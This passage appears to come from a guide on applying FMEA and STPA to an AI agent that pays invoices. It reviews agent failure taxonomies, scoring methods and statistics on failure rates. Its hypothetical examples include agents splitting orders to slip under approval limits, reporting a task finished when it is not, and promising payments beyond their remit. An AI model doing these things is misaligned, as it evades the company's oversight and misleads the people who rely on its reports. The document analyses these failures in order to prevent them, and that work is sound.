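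MAST fits less well when the agents belong to different owners. For example, a supplier's agent that chases unpaid invoices might negotiate with the customer's agent, and neither would see the other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. MAST also omits failures that occur only when agents have separate owners or private information.

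The taxonomy by Li and colleagues covers more of what surrounds an agent. It classifies each failure in three ways:

- **Failure type:** one of 65, such as misuse of a tool or input in the wrong format.
- **Workflow stage:** the model's training, understanding the goal, planning, carrying out the steps, or writing the final answer.
- **Agent capability:** perception, learning, reasoning, action, self-regulation, or interaction with people and other agents.

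The researchers collected 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub projects and another 397 from academic papers. An experienced software engineer labelled them, with a language model as a second reviewer. Another person then labelled a sample of 230 without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement between the two people on the failure type was 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for the papers, so careful readers often chose different types for the same failure. A team using the list needn't argue about a failure's type, as long as it records the failure in the table.

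Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. What people choose to report probably explains some of the difference. Still, a team that took its ideas only from research papers could spend the meeting on the agent's reasoning and forget to ask what happens when the payment system is down. Using only MAST would leave a similar gap, since 63% of the GitHub failures were of types with no counterpart in it, although it does make finer distinctions about how agents work together.

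Bi and colleagues offer a shorter list of ten failure modes, which they drew from failed runs and from earlier lists, including MAST:

- **Reasoning:** using the wrong information, lacking essential information, overlooking information from earlier in the run, and not following instructions.
- **Control flow:** carrying on after the task is complete, stopping before it is complete, and going round in a loop.
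- **Action:** doing something that contradicts the reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, and meeting an error while a tool runs.

To build a test collection, the researchers inserted failures into successful runs of three agent systems on web and programming tasks. They checked the results by hand and kept 303. The labels are reliable because the researchers knew which failure they had inserted. But they inserted roughly equal numbers of each type, so the collection can't show which failures are common.

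Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, studied work closer to an office job. He read the records of 900 runs in which three models, all now old, handled files, spreadsheets and databases. He noted patterns as they recurred, without a list of failure types set in advance. Agents acted on guesses when they could have looked something up, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, were misled by irrelevant data, and made clumsy errors when tasks became long. Replacing missing items is especially dangerous in accounts, where a plausible wrong entry is harder to spot than a gap.

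| Type of failure on the list | Source | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a step | Cemri and colleagues | Pays an invoice already paid |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | Cemri and colleagues | Charges a cost to one of two possible departments without asking |
| Outside tool fails | Li and colleagues | Matches against yesterday's delivery records because today's didn't load |
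| Input has the wrong format | Li and colleagues | Misses the second page of an invoice that arrives as two photos |
| Overlooks earlier information | Bi and colleagues | Pays an invoice that the supplier has withdrawn by email |
| Stops too early | Bi and colleagues | Handles 60 of the day's 100 invoices and reports that it has finished |
| Replaces a missing item | Roig | Links an invoice to the wrong order because the right one isn't there |

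The list of ten modes is the most practical for a meeting, since a six-step workflow produces 60 questions. The list of 65 types would produce 390, so it is better for one person to check it for gaps afterwards. MAST becomes more useful when a company has several agents. None of the lists shows how often a failure will happen in the team's own workflow.

### If the company adds more agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their 2025 guidance for companies that run several agents and control all of them. Besides errors that spread from agent to agent and similar models that fail together, they describe four more failure modes, each with an invented business example.

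Agents can misunderstand each other. For example, one agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. Another tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Agents can also reinforce each other's mistakes, as when a panel backs the first marketing plan that one agent argues for. They may also fail to consider what the others are about to do. In the report's example, one agent expects demand for old games consoles to surge, so a second orders large stocks while a third raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell.

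The last failure mode arises when agents have conflicting targets. One agent has to keep products in stock and another has to save cash. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. The invoice company has a similar limit. If it later gives a purchasing agent a target for speed, it should expect the agent to split some orders into purchases just under that limit, such as 4,999 euros.

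The guidance recommends investigating such failures through simulations, log analysis, comparison with a single agent or a human team, tests of particular abilities, and red teaming. For the supply chain in which an agent misreads a bar chart, the analysts would first test that agent on many styles of chart. They would then deliberately put the wrong figure into a simulated run, add up the resulting costs, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source. This provides measurements for two columns of an FMEA, the effect on the business and how anybody would notice the failure. The invoice team has to begin with estimates, but it can replace them once it has a working version to test.

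Simulations are usually simpler than real work, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor. If the agent paid 0.1% of test invoices twice and the team chose a factor of five, it would plan for 0.5%, or ten double payments a month. Choosing the factor takes judgment, and it should be larger when the simulation leaves out more. The guidance doesn't rate how serious each failure would be, because that depends on the business.

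### Five rows for the invoice agent

The rows below show one failure from each of steps 2 to 6. A complete table would have several rows for every step, including step 1, and the team would then score the failures to decide which to deal with first.

| Step and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the next step | Effect on the business | Existing control | How anybody would notice | Owner |
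|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Match to an order, so that the company pays only for what it ordered and received | Links the invoice to a different open order from the same supplier | No order matches, and the agent picks the closest one | Step 3 charges the wrong department | The company pays for goods that nobody ordered | An instruction to pass unmatched invoices to a clerk | The buyer finds the order already used when its real invoice arrives, perhaps weeks later | Buyer |
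| 3. Code the cost, so that each department's accounts are right | Codes warehouse rent as office supplies | The new warehouse has no code yet, and the agent picks the closest one | None that day; next month the agent copies the code from this invoice | Managers make decisions on wrong figures | None | The accountant sees an odd total after the month has closed | Accountant |
| 4. Update bank details, so that payments reach the supplier | Replaces a supplier's account number with one from a forged email | "On request" doesn't say who may ask or what proof they need | Step 5 sends the supplier's payments to the fraudster | The company loses the money and still owes the supplier | None on the change; the manager approves payments of 5,000 euros or more but may not see that the account is new | The supplier asks why it hasn't received its money | Finance manager |
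| 5. Schedule payment, so that the company pays each invoice once and on time | Pays an invoice already paid | The payment system accepts a payment but times out before confirming it, and the agent tries again | Step 6 sends two notices | The company is short of the money until the supplier returns it | None below 5,000 euros | The supplier mentions it, or the accountant finds it on the bank statement | Person who set up the permissions |
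| 6. Notify the supplier, so that it knows what it will receive and when | Announces a payment that the finance manager hasn't approved | The agent reads the amount and date but overlooks the approval status | None; nobody can recall the email | The supplier relies on a promise that the company may not keep | None | The supplier complains to a mailbox where nobody reads the replies | Buyer |

The row for step 5 covers only double payments caused by time-outs. A supplier may also send a reminder with the invoice attached, which the agent mistakes for a new invoice and pays again. This cause needs a separate row because a fix for time-outs wouldn't prevent it.

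In every row, people notice the failure only after it has taken effect, and in three of them the company may first hear of it from a supplier. This is easy to miss in the specification, where each step looks reasonable. In the row for step 3, the "next step" may be the same step a month later. The agent looks at past invoices to choose a code, so it can repeat its own mistake, which would explain how the rent in the accountant's premortem answer stayed wrong from January to May.

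### Failures that need two steps

According to CSIRO, FMEA can't detect complex failures of the whole system, a weakness that matters for the forged email. Suppose the team counts the notice in step 6 as a safeguard, because a supplier that hears of a payment but doesn't receive it will complain. The fraudster's email could ask for a new contact address as well as a new account number. The permission in step 4 lets the agent edit every field of the record, so the agent would change both, and the notice would go to the fraudster. Somebody working on the row for step 4 would assume that the notice reaches the supplier, while somebody working on step 6 would assume that the address on file is right.

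Mercolli and colleagues added a fault tree to their table to find such connections. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back through everything that could lead to it. The analyst joins events with an "or" if any one of them is enough, and with an "and" if all of them have to happen. In the hospital, a faulty result from the model leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The researchers treat such an "and" as a safety feature, though they advise against relying on a single one.

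For the invoice agent, the outcome at the top of the tree could be "a fraudster receives a supplier's money". This happens only if a false account number is on file and nobody stops the payment before the 4 p.m. payment run. One email can cause both conditions, so the "and" is less safe than it looks. The team should draw a small tree like this for each of the worst effects in its table and look for a shared cause under every "and". STPA is the better method when the problem lies in how people, software and the agent instruct one another.

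### Behaviour that nobody can list in full

The hospital's model was easy to fit into a table because all it did was mark scans for a physician to read. Mercolli and colleagues say that their method would stay the same if a model acted on patients directly. That may be true of the procedure, but the table would be much harder to complete, because an agent chooses its own actions and some of these will be outside the steps that the team wrote down. For example, the invoice agent's specification doesn't include settling disputes, but the agent could answer an angry supplier by promising to pay a late fee.

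The lists of observed failures help only in part. Li and colleagues tested their list on 69 failures from studies published after they had collected their data, and 68 fitted an existing type, so the general types seem fairly stable. But a type such as "misuse of a tool" covers an unlimited number of specific acts, and the team has to think of the ones that would hurt its own company. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that different models also fail in characteristic ways, so the team needs to review its table when the model changes.

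An agent's permissions are easier to list than everything it might do. The invoice agent has six, one for each step. For each permission, the team can add a row in which the agent uses it for something other than the step's function, and work out the worst result. In step 4, the agent could overwrite the bank details of every supplier on file. In step 6, it could send one supplier's prices to a competitor. The team can write these rows without knowing why an agent would misuse its permissions.

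## Scoring the failures and deciding which come first

A full failure table for the invoice agent could have 50 or more rows, and the team won't be able to fix every failure before launch. FMEA teams have traditionally decided which failures to fix first by giving each row three scores and multiplying them. The method is quick, but for the invoice agent it ranks a bookkeeping error above a fraud.

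### The risk priority number

The result of the multiplication is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

S is severity (how bad the effect is), O is occurrence (how often the failure happens), and D is detection (how hard the failure is to notice). Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. Detection is easy to get backwards because a high score means the failure will probably go unnoticed.

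The team needs a description for each score, because otherwise two people might score the same failure 7 and 4. Mercolli and colleagues use percentages in their hospital example. The lowest occurrence score is for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and the highest is for failures in more than 5%. The lowest detection score means a failure has less than a 0.01% chance of going unnoticed, and the highest means the chance is more than 20%, so a check that misses one failure in four gets the worst score.

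People who pay invoices may find it easier to think in days and months. The scale below is for a company with 2,000 invoices a month, so once a working day means 1% of invoices and once a month means 0.05%. Each band has two scores, and the higher one is for the worse half.

| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few minutes of extra work | Once a year or less | Software blocks it, or someone always sees it before it takes effect |
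| 3–4 | Wrong records, but no lost money | Up to once a month | Someone usually sees it before it takes effect |
| 5–6 | Money leaves by mistake, but the company gets it back | Up to once a week | A routine check finds it within the month |
| 7–8 | A permanent loss that the company can easily absorb | Up to once a working day | Someone may find it after the month's accounts have closed |
| 9–10 | A large permanent loss, or serious harm to people outside the company | More than once a working day | The company hears of it from an outsider, or never |

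The team can now score three failures from its table. It expects a convincing email with forged bank details about once a year, a wrong cost code about once a day, and a double payment about once a month.

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes a cost wrongly | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Saves forged bank details | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| Pays an invoice already paid | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |

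If the team worked down this list, it would correct the cost codes before it stopped the agent from sending a supplier's money to a fraudster.

Once the team has filled in the column for existing controls, it can score each row again. In the hospital table, an unreliable model gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest number in the analysis. Mercolli and colleagues suggest lowering its detection score in a second round to allow for the physician's review. The invoice team could do the same for payments that the finance manager approves, but not for smaller ones, so it should split any row that covers both.

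### Why the trivial error comes first

The three FMEA scores are ranks, so they show that one failure is worse than another but not by how much. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) calls their product "nonsense squared" because multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, and the scores have neither. Celsius, for example, has equal steps but no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

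The steps between scores can be very unequal. In the occurrence scale printed in *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure*, a score of 8 means one failure in 8 cases, 4 means one in 2,000, and 2 means one in 150,000. Going from 4 to 8 doubles the RPN, but the failure becomes 250 times as frequent.

The order of the rows can therefore depend on how the team numbers its bands. Suppose it numbers the five bands of its own scale from 1 to 5. The wrong cost code gets 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 and the forged bank details get 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, so the cost code still comes first. Now suppose the team numbers the same bands 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, because each seems about three times as bad as the one before. The cost code gets 3 × 27 × 27 = 2,187 and the forged bank details get 81 × 1 × 81 = 6,561, so the order reverses even though each failure is still in the same bands.

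Small disagreements over a score can also change the RPN considerably. If one person gives forged emails an occurrence score of 3 instead of 2, the RPN rises from 180 to 270. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows that the size of the change depends on the other two scores. Raising severity, the first factor, by one point increases 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 to 256, but increases 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 only to 216.

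Very different failures can also have the same RPN. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, and 24 combinations give an RPN of 120, as the double payment did. Barsalou (2022) picks out two of these combinations in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 threatens someone's life, though a good check usually catches it. Customers barely notice a failure with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10.

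Engineers have long known about these problems. According to Quality Digest (2020), the car industry's older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The manual from AIAG (2008), the American car industry's standards group, suggested not using the RPN as the main measure of risk. But the RPN is easy to calculate in a spreadsheet, and people still use it, for example in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*. Someone judging a finished FMEA will probably see an RPN, and should ask for the three separate scores and sort the rows by severity.

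### Ranking without multiplication

Wheeler suggests writing the three scores side by side instead of multiplying them. Each score runs from 1 to 5, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. With the five bands above, the forged bank details become 515, the double payment 323 and the wrong cost code 244. Sorting these numbers from high to low ranks the failures by severity, with ties broken by occurrence and then detection.

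The weakness of this ranking is that severity always takes priority over how often a failure happens and how hard it is to catch. A failure coded 511 is extremely rare and easy to catch, but it ranks above one coded 455, which is nearly as bad, happens every day and goes unnoticed. A reader of Wheeler's column raised this objection. It is fair, so the team should use common sense when reading the top of the list.

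The car industry now uses a lookup table called Action Priority to decide which failures come first. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German industry association, introduces a joint German and American handbook that replaces the RPN with this method. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) also includes it. The analyst looks up the three scores in the table and reads off High, Medium or Low. For a High, the team must improve the design or write down why the current controls are enough. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low, it may leave things as they are.

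Barsalou condenses the several-page table into a single matrix. In his matrix, the forged bank details are High, the wrong cost code is Medium and the double payment is Low. Severity counts most, but a frequent minor failure can still rank above a rarer one that costs more.

In the matrix, any failure with an occurrence score of 1 is Low, even at severity 10. If the invoice team gave forged emails a 1 instead of a 2, the worst failure in its table would drop from High to Low. Both scores mean "once a year or less" on the team's scale, and nobody can tell them apart for an agent that hasn't started work. The car industry can use a score of 1 more safely because it has decades of data on similar parts. An office team that uses the matrix is also adopting priorities set for cars, where a severity of 10 means danger to life.

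Action Priority doesn't necessarily save work, either. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found that about 32% were rated High. Just over half were rated High or Medium, about as many as had an RPN of 100 or more. Real tables don't contain random scores, so their proportions will vary.

A coarser option comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, which sorts failures into four levels of severity. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt the levels to agents and attach a response to each:

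- **Level 1, catastrophic:** the failure undermines the whole process, so the company stops the automated work and alerts someone at once.
- **Level 2, critical:** the results are materially wrong, so a person must review them before anyone relies on them.
- **Level 3, marginal:** the results are worse but usable, so people check a sample from time to time.
- **Level 4, negligible:** software can handle the failure, or it can wait.

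Forged bank details would be level 1 for the invoice team, because after one such change nobody can trust the other account numbers on file. A double payment would be level 2 and a wrong cost code level 3. The levels are too coarse to rank 50 rows, but with them the team argues about what should happen after a failure, which is easier to settle than whether the failure scores a 6 or a 7.

| Failure | RPN | Wheeler's code | Action Priority | Severity level |
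|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves forged bank details | 180 | 515 | High | 1 |
| Pays an invoice already paid | 120 | 323 | Low | 2 |
| Codes a cost wrongly | 192 | 244 | Medium | 3 |

All three alternatives rank the forged bank details first, but they rank the other two failures differently. The team can't use a formula to decide whether one double payment a month is worse than 20 wrong cost codes, so it has to make that judgment itself.

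For an agent that hasn't launched, it makes sense to sort failures by severity level first and use occurrence and detection only to rank them within a level. The team can work out severity from what it already knows, such as the agent's permissions and the amounts on the invoices. Occurrence is mostly a guess at this stage, so a low estimate should never be enough to remove a level 1 failure from the list.

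### Estimating how often an agent will fail

Experience with a process doesn't guarantee good estimates. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to do an FMEA of prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics, then compared the teams' scores with three years of incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also gave much higher severity scores. Only 13 incidents matched a failure in the tables, and staff don't report everything, so the teams may have been more accurate than the comparison suggests. But their scores had no reliable connection with the records. Two teams that score the same process can also disagree.

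The invoice team should therefore start with its own records. It can count last year's double payments, the forged emails the clerk caught, and the times the payment system failed to respond. These figures describe the conditions the agent works in, but the team has to run the agent to learn how it behaves in them.

Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose the agent gets each of its six steps right 99% of the time, and an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. The chance that it gets a whole invoice right is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. The other 5.9% of invoices, about 117 a month, contain at least one error. To reduce this to 20 a month, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.83% of the time.

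Many of those errors will be harmless, so the team also needs a rate for each serious failure. It can set an upper limit on that rate from test runs in which the failure never occurs. If the failure occurs in a run with probability p, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit with 95% confidence.

For 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. An agent that fails on one invoice in a hundred would still get through 300 runs without a mistake about one time in 20. At 2,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures a month, which is an occurrence score of 8 on the team's scale. The 300 runs therefore rule out only scores of 9 and 10. To show that a failure happens no more than once a month, the team would need about 6,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit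 rises to about 1.6%, or 32 invoices a month.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The limit is not a prediction. The agent may be much better than that, and the team just doesn't have the evidence yet.

The team can often use fewer runs if it measures how often a trigger occurs separately from how the agent responds to it. For example, 300 ordinary runs may not include any of the time-outs that can lead to double payments. The team can instead build a test payment system that times out on purpose and run the agent on it 300 times. If the agent never pays twice in those runs, it probably pays twice after fewer than 1% of time-outs. If the records show four time-outs a month, that means at most 0.04 double payments a month, or about one every two years. The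 same runs can later count towards a launch test.

### Shared causes, attackers and updates

These sums assume that failures are independent, that test cases resemble real ones and that the agent stays the same. Any of these assumptions can be false for an agent.

Errors in different steps can share a cause, such as a smudged scan. In the extreme case, every step fails on the same 1% of invoices, so only 20 invoices a month contain errors instead of 117, but those 20 have an error at every step.

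Shared causes also make a second model less effective at checking the first. Suppose the agent processes 2,000 invoices a month and misreads 1% of them, and the second model misses 1% of those errors. If the two models fail independently, one invoice in 10,000 gets through with an error, or about one every five months. If both misread the same smudged invoices, as many as 20 errors a month could get through. Testing each model alone won't show which figure is closer to the truth, so the team has to test the second model on invoices that the first one got wrong.

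Test runs can also share causes of failure. If the team runs the agent 30 times on each of ten invoices, the 300 runs cover only ten kinds of difficulty. The 1% limit then applies to those ten invoices, not to the next one a supplier sends.

Attackers make a fixed failure rate close to meaningless because they learn from each attempt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector. An attacker who fails 100 times learns from those failures before trying again, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk that one succeeds. A fraudster who has used a forged email to change one supplier's account number can also send the same text in the name of 50 other suppliers, so a failure that the team expected once a year can happen 50 times in a morning.

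The team's occurrence score of 2 for forged bank details only reflects how often fraudsters wrote in the past, when an experienced clerk was reading the emails. For attacks, it is safer to assume that such an email will arrive and to ask what the agent would do with it. Safety engineers sometimes take a similar approach to software in general, assuming it will fail unless they have evidence otherwise.

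An update to the model can make earlier test results out of date. Six thousand clean runs with the old model are only weak evidence about the new one, even if the new one is better on average. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that a hospital keep its own set of test cases, including damaged and faulty ones, and run them independently of the vendor, both regularly and after each software update. The invoice team could keep a set of difficult invoices for the same purpose. It should also record the model's version and the date next to every occurrence score, so readers can see which scores are out of date.

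### Sorting the problems of a running system

Severity scores can also help after an agent has started work, when automatic monitors may report more problems than anyone can read. Boston and colleagues tried this on a simulated audit. They generated invoices, purchase orders, bank statements and other records for 120 fictional manufacturing companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second version of the records with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a supplier whose details didn't match. An agent system then processed all 220 sets.

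The researchers knew the system was unfinished. It read every document as an invoice, the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare, and the system found no errors in any run.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The researchers' method ranks findings by severity × probability × exposure, where exposure means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. In the experiment they used severity alone, because they could not estimate probability or exposure from a single simulated system. Their rule sent the 10,210 findings at severity level 3 to automated tracking and the 243 at level 2 to people, who therefore had to review about one finding in 43.

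This saving is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from one monitor that raised an alarm in every run because the simulator had counted hidden Mac files as documents. Without that mistake, only 23 remain. The system also read every document as an invoice, and this one defect caused 10,057 of the findings that went to automated tracking. It helped make the system useless for its purpose, but the rule never sent any of these findings to a person because each counted as marginal on its own.

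The monitors also produced the same pattern of findings whether or not the records contained a planted error. Boston and colleagues conclude that defects in how the parts fit together can hide mistakes in individual tasks, so a company should start monitoring early and repair those defects first. That is plausible for defects that affect every document in the same way, as these did, but a defect that appears only with long documents, for example, would hide fewer mistakes.

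Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, a vendor in this field, and they tested one system with defects they already knew about. Their method also needs monitoring data from a system that is already running, so it can't replace scoring at the design stage. But the experiment suggests that a team should group the rows of any failure table by cause before ranking them, because 50 marginal failures with the same cause may amount to one serious failure.

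### Estimating the risk that remains

Multiplication is valid when the numbers are real quantities. The invoice team could estimate that a forged email succeeds once every two years and costs 50,000 euros, which averages about 2,080 euros a month. Correcting twenty wrong cost codes a month might take the accountant five hours and cost 200 euros. One double payment might take two hours of phone calls and cost 80 euros. The fraud now comes first by a wide margin. Even if it happened only once in ten years, it would average about 420 euros a month and still come first, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate to decide what to fix first. The monthly average doesn't show, however, that the 50,000 euros would be lost all at once.

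Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a more elaborate calculation. They first describe how a failure travels through a system, for example from a false record to a wrong decision and then to a customer. They then calculate the risk of that path:

Risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily an attacker can exploit it. S is the severity of the final consequence, and A is how far the damage spreads along the way. K is the effect of the controls, calculated from a model of how the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected and catastrophic. It equals the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them, so a K of 2 means the controls halve the chance.

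One of the researchers' two examples is a bank's agent that processes loan documents. Its controls have a K of 1.34, so they reduce the modelled chance of a catastrophe from about 30% to 22%. Its risk score is 966,412, compared with 2,563,283 for the other example, a warehouse robot. The scores have no unit, and the researchers say they are useful only for comparisons. Both examples cover three quarters of a second. That may suit a robot that has to stop before it hits someone, but a fraud against the invoice agent could go on for weeks.

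K improves on a detection score because it is a true ratio that a team could in principle measure. For now, the calculation depends on values that experts assign, and Karim and colleagues leave replacing these with measurements to future work. They also treat the factors in the numerator as independent, although attackers probably try more often when an attack is easy. They ran 5,000 simulations with varied inputs to get a range of scores for the bank's agent, but that range reflects their assumptions about the inputs, not observed failures. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise, which is a risk with a six-digit score based on expert guesses.

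The calculation of K includes a control only if it lies on the path the failure takes, and a team can apply this rule without any of the mathematics. For example, the finance manager's approval of large payments doesn't protect against a forged account number on a 3,000-euro invoice, so the team should score that failure as if the approval didn't exist.

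## Analysing the workflow as a control system with STPA

The payment system requires the finance manager's approval for every payment of 5,000 euros or more. But 12,000 euros can still leave the company for a single order without his approval, even if nobody makes a mistake. An FMEA team looks for steps that go wrong, so it can easily overlook such a case. An STPA team starts from the losses and works down to the instructions that could cause them.

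### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas begin with the people who have a stake in the system. The analyst asks what each of them values and turns each value into a loss. The company values its money, suppliers value prompt payment, and department heads value accurate accounts. The invoice team's losses could be:

- **L1:** The company loses money that it didn't owe.
- **L2:** A supplier doesn't receive its money on time.
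- **L3:** Managers make decisions on wrong figures.
- **L4:** Prices or bank details reach outsiders.

Losses can depend on things the team can't control, such as whether a fraudster writes to the company. Hazards should be states of the workflow that the team can prevent. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can't control a wind that blows towards a city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The invoice team could list these hazards, each with the losses it can lead to:

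- **H1:** Money goes to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier (L1, L2).
- **H2:** Payments for one order reach 5,000 euros without the finance manager's approval (L1).
- **H3:** The company pays for something that it didn't order, didn't receive or has already paid for (L1).
- **H4:** A valid invoice remains unpaid after its due date (L2).
- **H5:** The accounts show a cost under the wrong code (L3).
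- **H6:** One supplier's prices or bank details go to another (L4).

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Each should describe the whole workflow rather than one part of it, so "the agent misreads an invoice" is a possible cause to examine in a later step of the analysis. They also avoid the word "unsafe" in hazard descriptions, because it leaves unclear what to prevent.

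H2 is based on the purpose of the approval rule, which is that a manager looks at every large purchase before the company pays for it. The team could easily have copied the payment system's rule instead and written "A payment of 5,000 euros or more leaves without approval". The system already prevents that, so the hazard would have looked solved. STPA doesn't guarantee the better wording, so somebody has to ask what the 5,000-euro limit is for.

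The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint that forbids it. The constraint for H2 is that payments for one order must not reach 5,000 euros without the finance manager's approval. A second constraint can require that, if the first is violated, the manager finds out before the next payment run. Neither constraint specifies a technical solution, because choosing one this early could rule out better ones.

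### The control diagram

The second step is to draw a diagram of who instructs whom. A controller is a person or piece of software that gives instructions to achieve a goal. Its instructions are called control actions, and the information it gets back about their results is called feedback. The controllers with the most authority go at the top, with arrows down for control actions and arrows up for feedback. A downward arrow means only that the design has a way to give the instruction, and the recipient may still ignore it.

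In the invoice workflow, the finance manager is at the top, followed by the agent, the payment system and the company's money. The manager also has an arrow directly to the payment system, because he approves large payments there.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets the agent's task; approves large payments; blocks payments to a supplier | A list of payments waiting for approval | Smaller payments; the total for each order; whether an account number is new |
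| Agent | Schedules and cancels payments; changes bank details | Replies from the payment system | Whether a payment went through after a time-out; earlier payments for the same order |
| Payment system | Holds large payments for approval; sends the others to the bank at 4 p.m. | The manager's approvals; the bank's confirmations | Which order a payment belongs to |

To fill in the last column, the team can go through each controller's responsibilities, ask what the controller needs to know to carry them out, and look for the source of that information. The finance manager is responsible for large purchases, so he needs to know the total the company is about to pay for an order, but nothing in the draft gives him that figure. In this case, the team can find the problem behind H2 from the diagram alone.

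Leveson and Thomas give an example of the harm missing feedback can do. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the missing movement was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

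### Unsafe control actions

Next, the team asks how each control action could create a hazard. The table shows the answers under four headings for one action of each controller.

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent schedules a payment | Leaves out an invoice that is due (H4) | Schedules an invoice that the company has already paid (H3) | Schedules a payment before the goods arrive (H3) | Not applicable, because scheduling has no duration |
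| Payment system sends a payment to the bank | Keeps back an approved payment until after its due date (H4) | Sends a payment that brings the total for an order to 5,000 euros or more without approval (H2) | Sends a payment before a cancellation takes effect (H3) | Not applicable, because each payment is a single event |
| Finance manager blocks payments to a supplier | Sets no block after the supplier reports a forged email (H1) | Blocks another supplier with a similar name (H4) | Sets the block after the 4 p.m. run has left (H1) | Lifts the block before anyone has confirmed the account number (H1), or forgets to lift it (H4) |

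A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the action, the conditions and the hazard. The conditions should describe what is true, not what the controller assumes. For example, the agent schedules a payment "when the company has already paid the invoice". If the agent does this because it believes the invoice is unpaid, the team records that belief as a cause in the next step.

The team should ignore existing safeguards here, as on the first pass through the failure table. It should also treat people the same way as software. The finance manager has his own row, and his mistakes go under the same four headings as the agent's.

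### Three invoices for one order

In the last step, the team works out how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas call these explanations loss scenarios. A controller may follow a bad rule, break down, or receive a bad instruction from another controller. Its process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls, may also be wrong because feedback is false, misread, late or missing from the design. The team also looks for good instructions that have no effect, such as a cancellation that reaches the payment system just after 4 p.m.

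For H2, suppose a buyer orders warehouse shelving for 12,000 euros. The supplier delivers it in three lots and sends an invoice for 4,000 euros with each. The agent correctly matches each invoice to the order and the delivery, and schedules the payment. The payment system checks each payment against the limit and sends it.

| Invoice | Amount in euros | Check on the single payment | Total for the order in euros | Check on the total |
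|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | Passes | 4,000 | Passes |
| Second | 4,000 | Passes | 8,000 | Needs approval |
| Third | 4,000 | Passes | 12,000 | Needs approval |

The draft checks each payment only on its own, so all three go out without approval. No part has broken and nobody has cheated; many suppliers send an invoice with each delivery. The company may lose nothing, but if the shelving is overpriced, or the buyer ordered it from a relative's firm, the manager has had no chance to notice.

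Several features of the design combine to cause this. The payment system can't add up the payments for an order if its entries contain only the supplier, amount and date. The agent can see the link to the order in the accounting system, but its specification doesn't require it to add up earlier payments. The finance manager sees nothing on his approval list, so he has no reason to ask about the payments.

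A team filling in a failure table tends to miss this hazard because it considers one step at a time, usually for one invoice. At step 2, the agent has found the right order, and at step 5, it has paid the right supplier the right amount, once and on time, so the team has no failure to record in either row. Nothing in the table prompts anyone to add up the payments. The team can add the hazard once somebody has thought of it, and the buyer came close in the premortem with the supplier that split its invoices on purpose.

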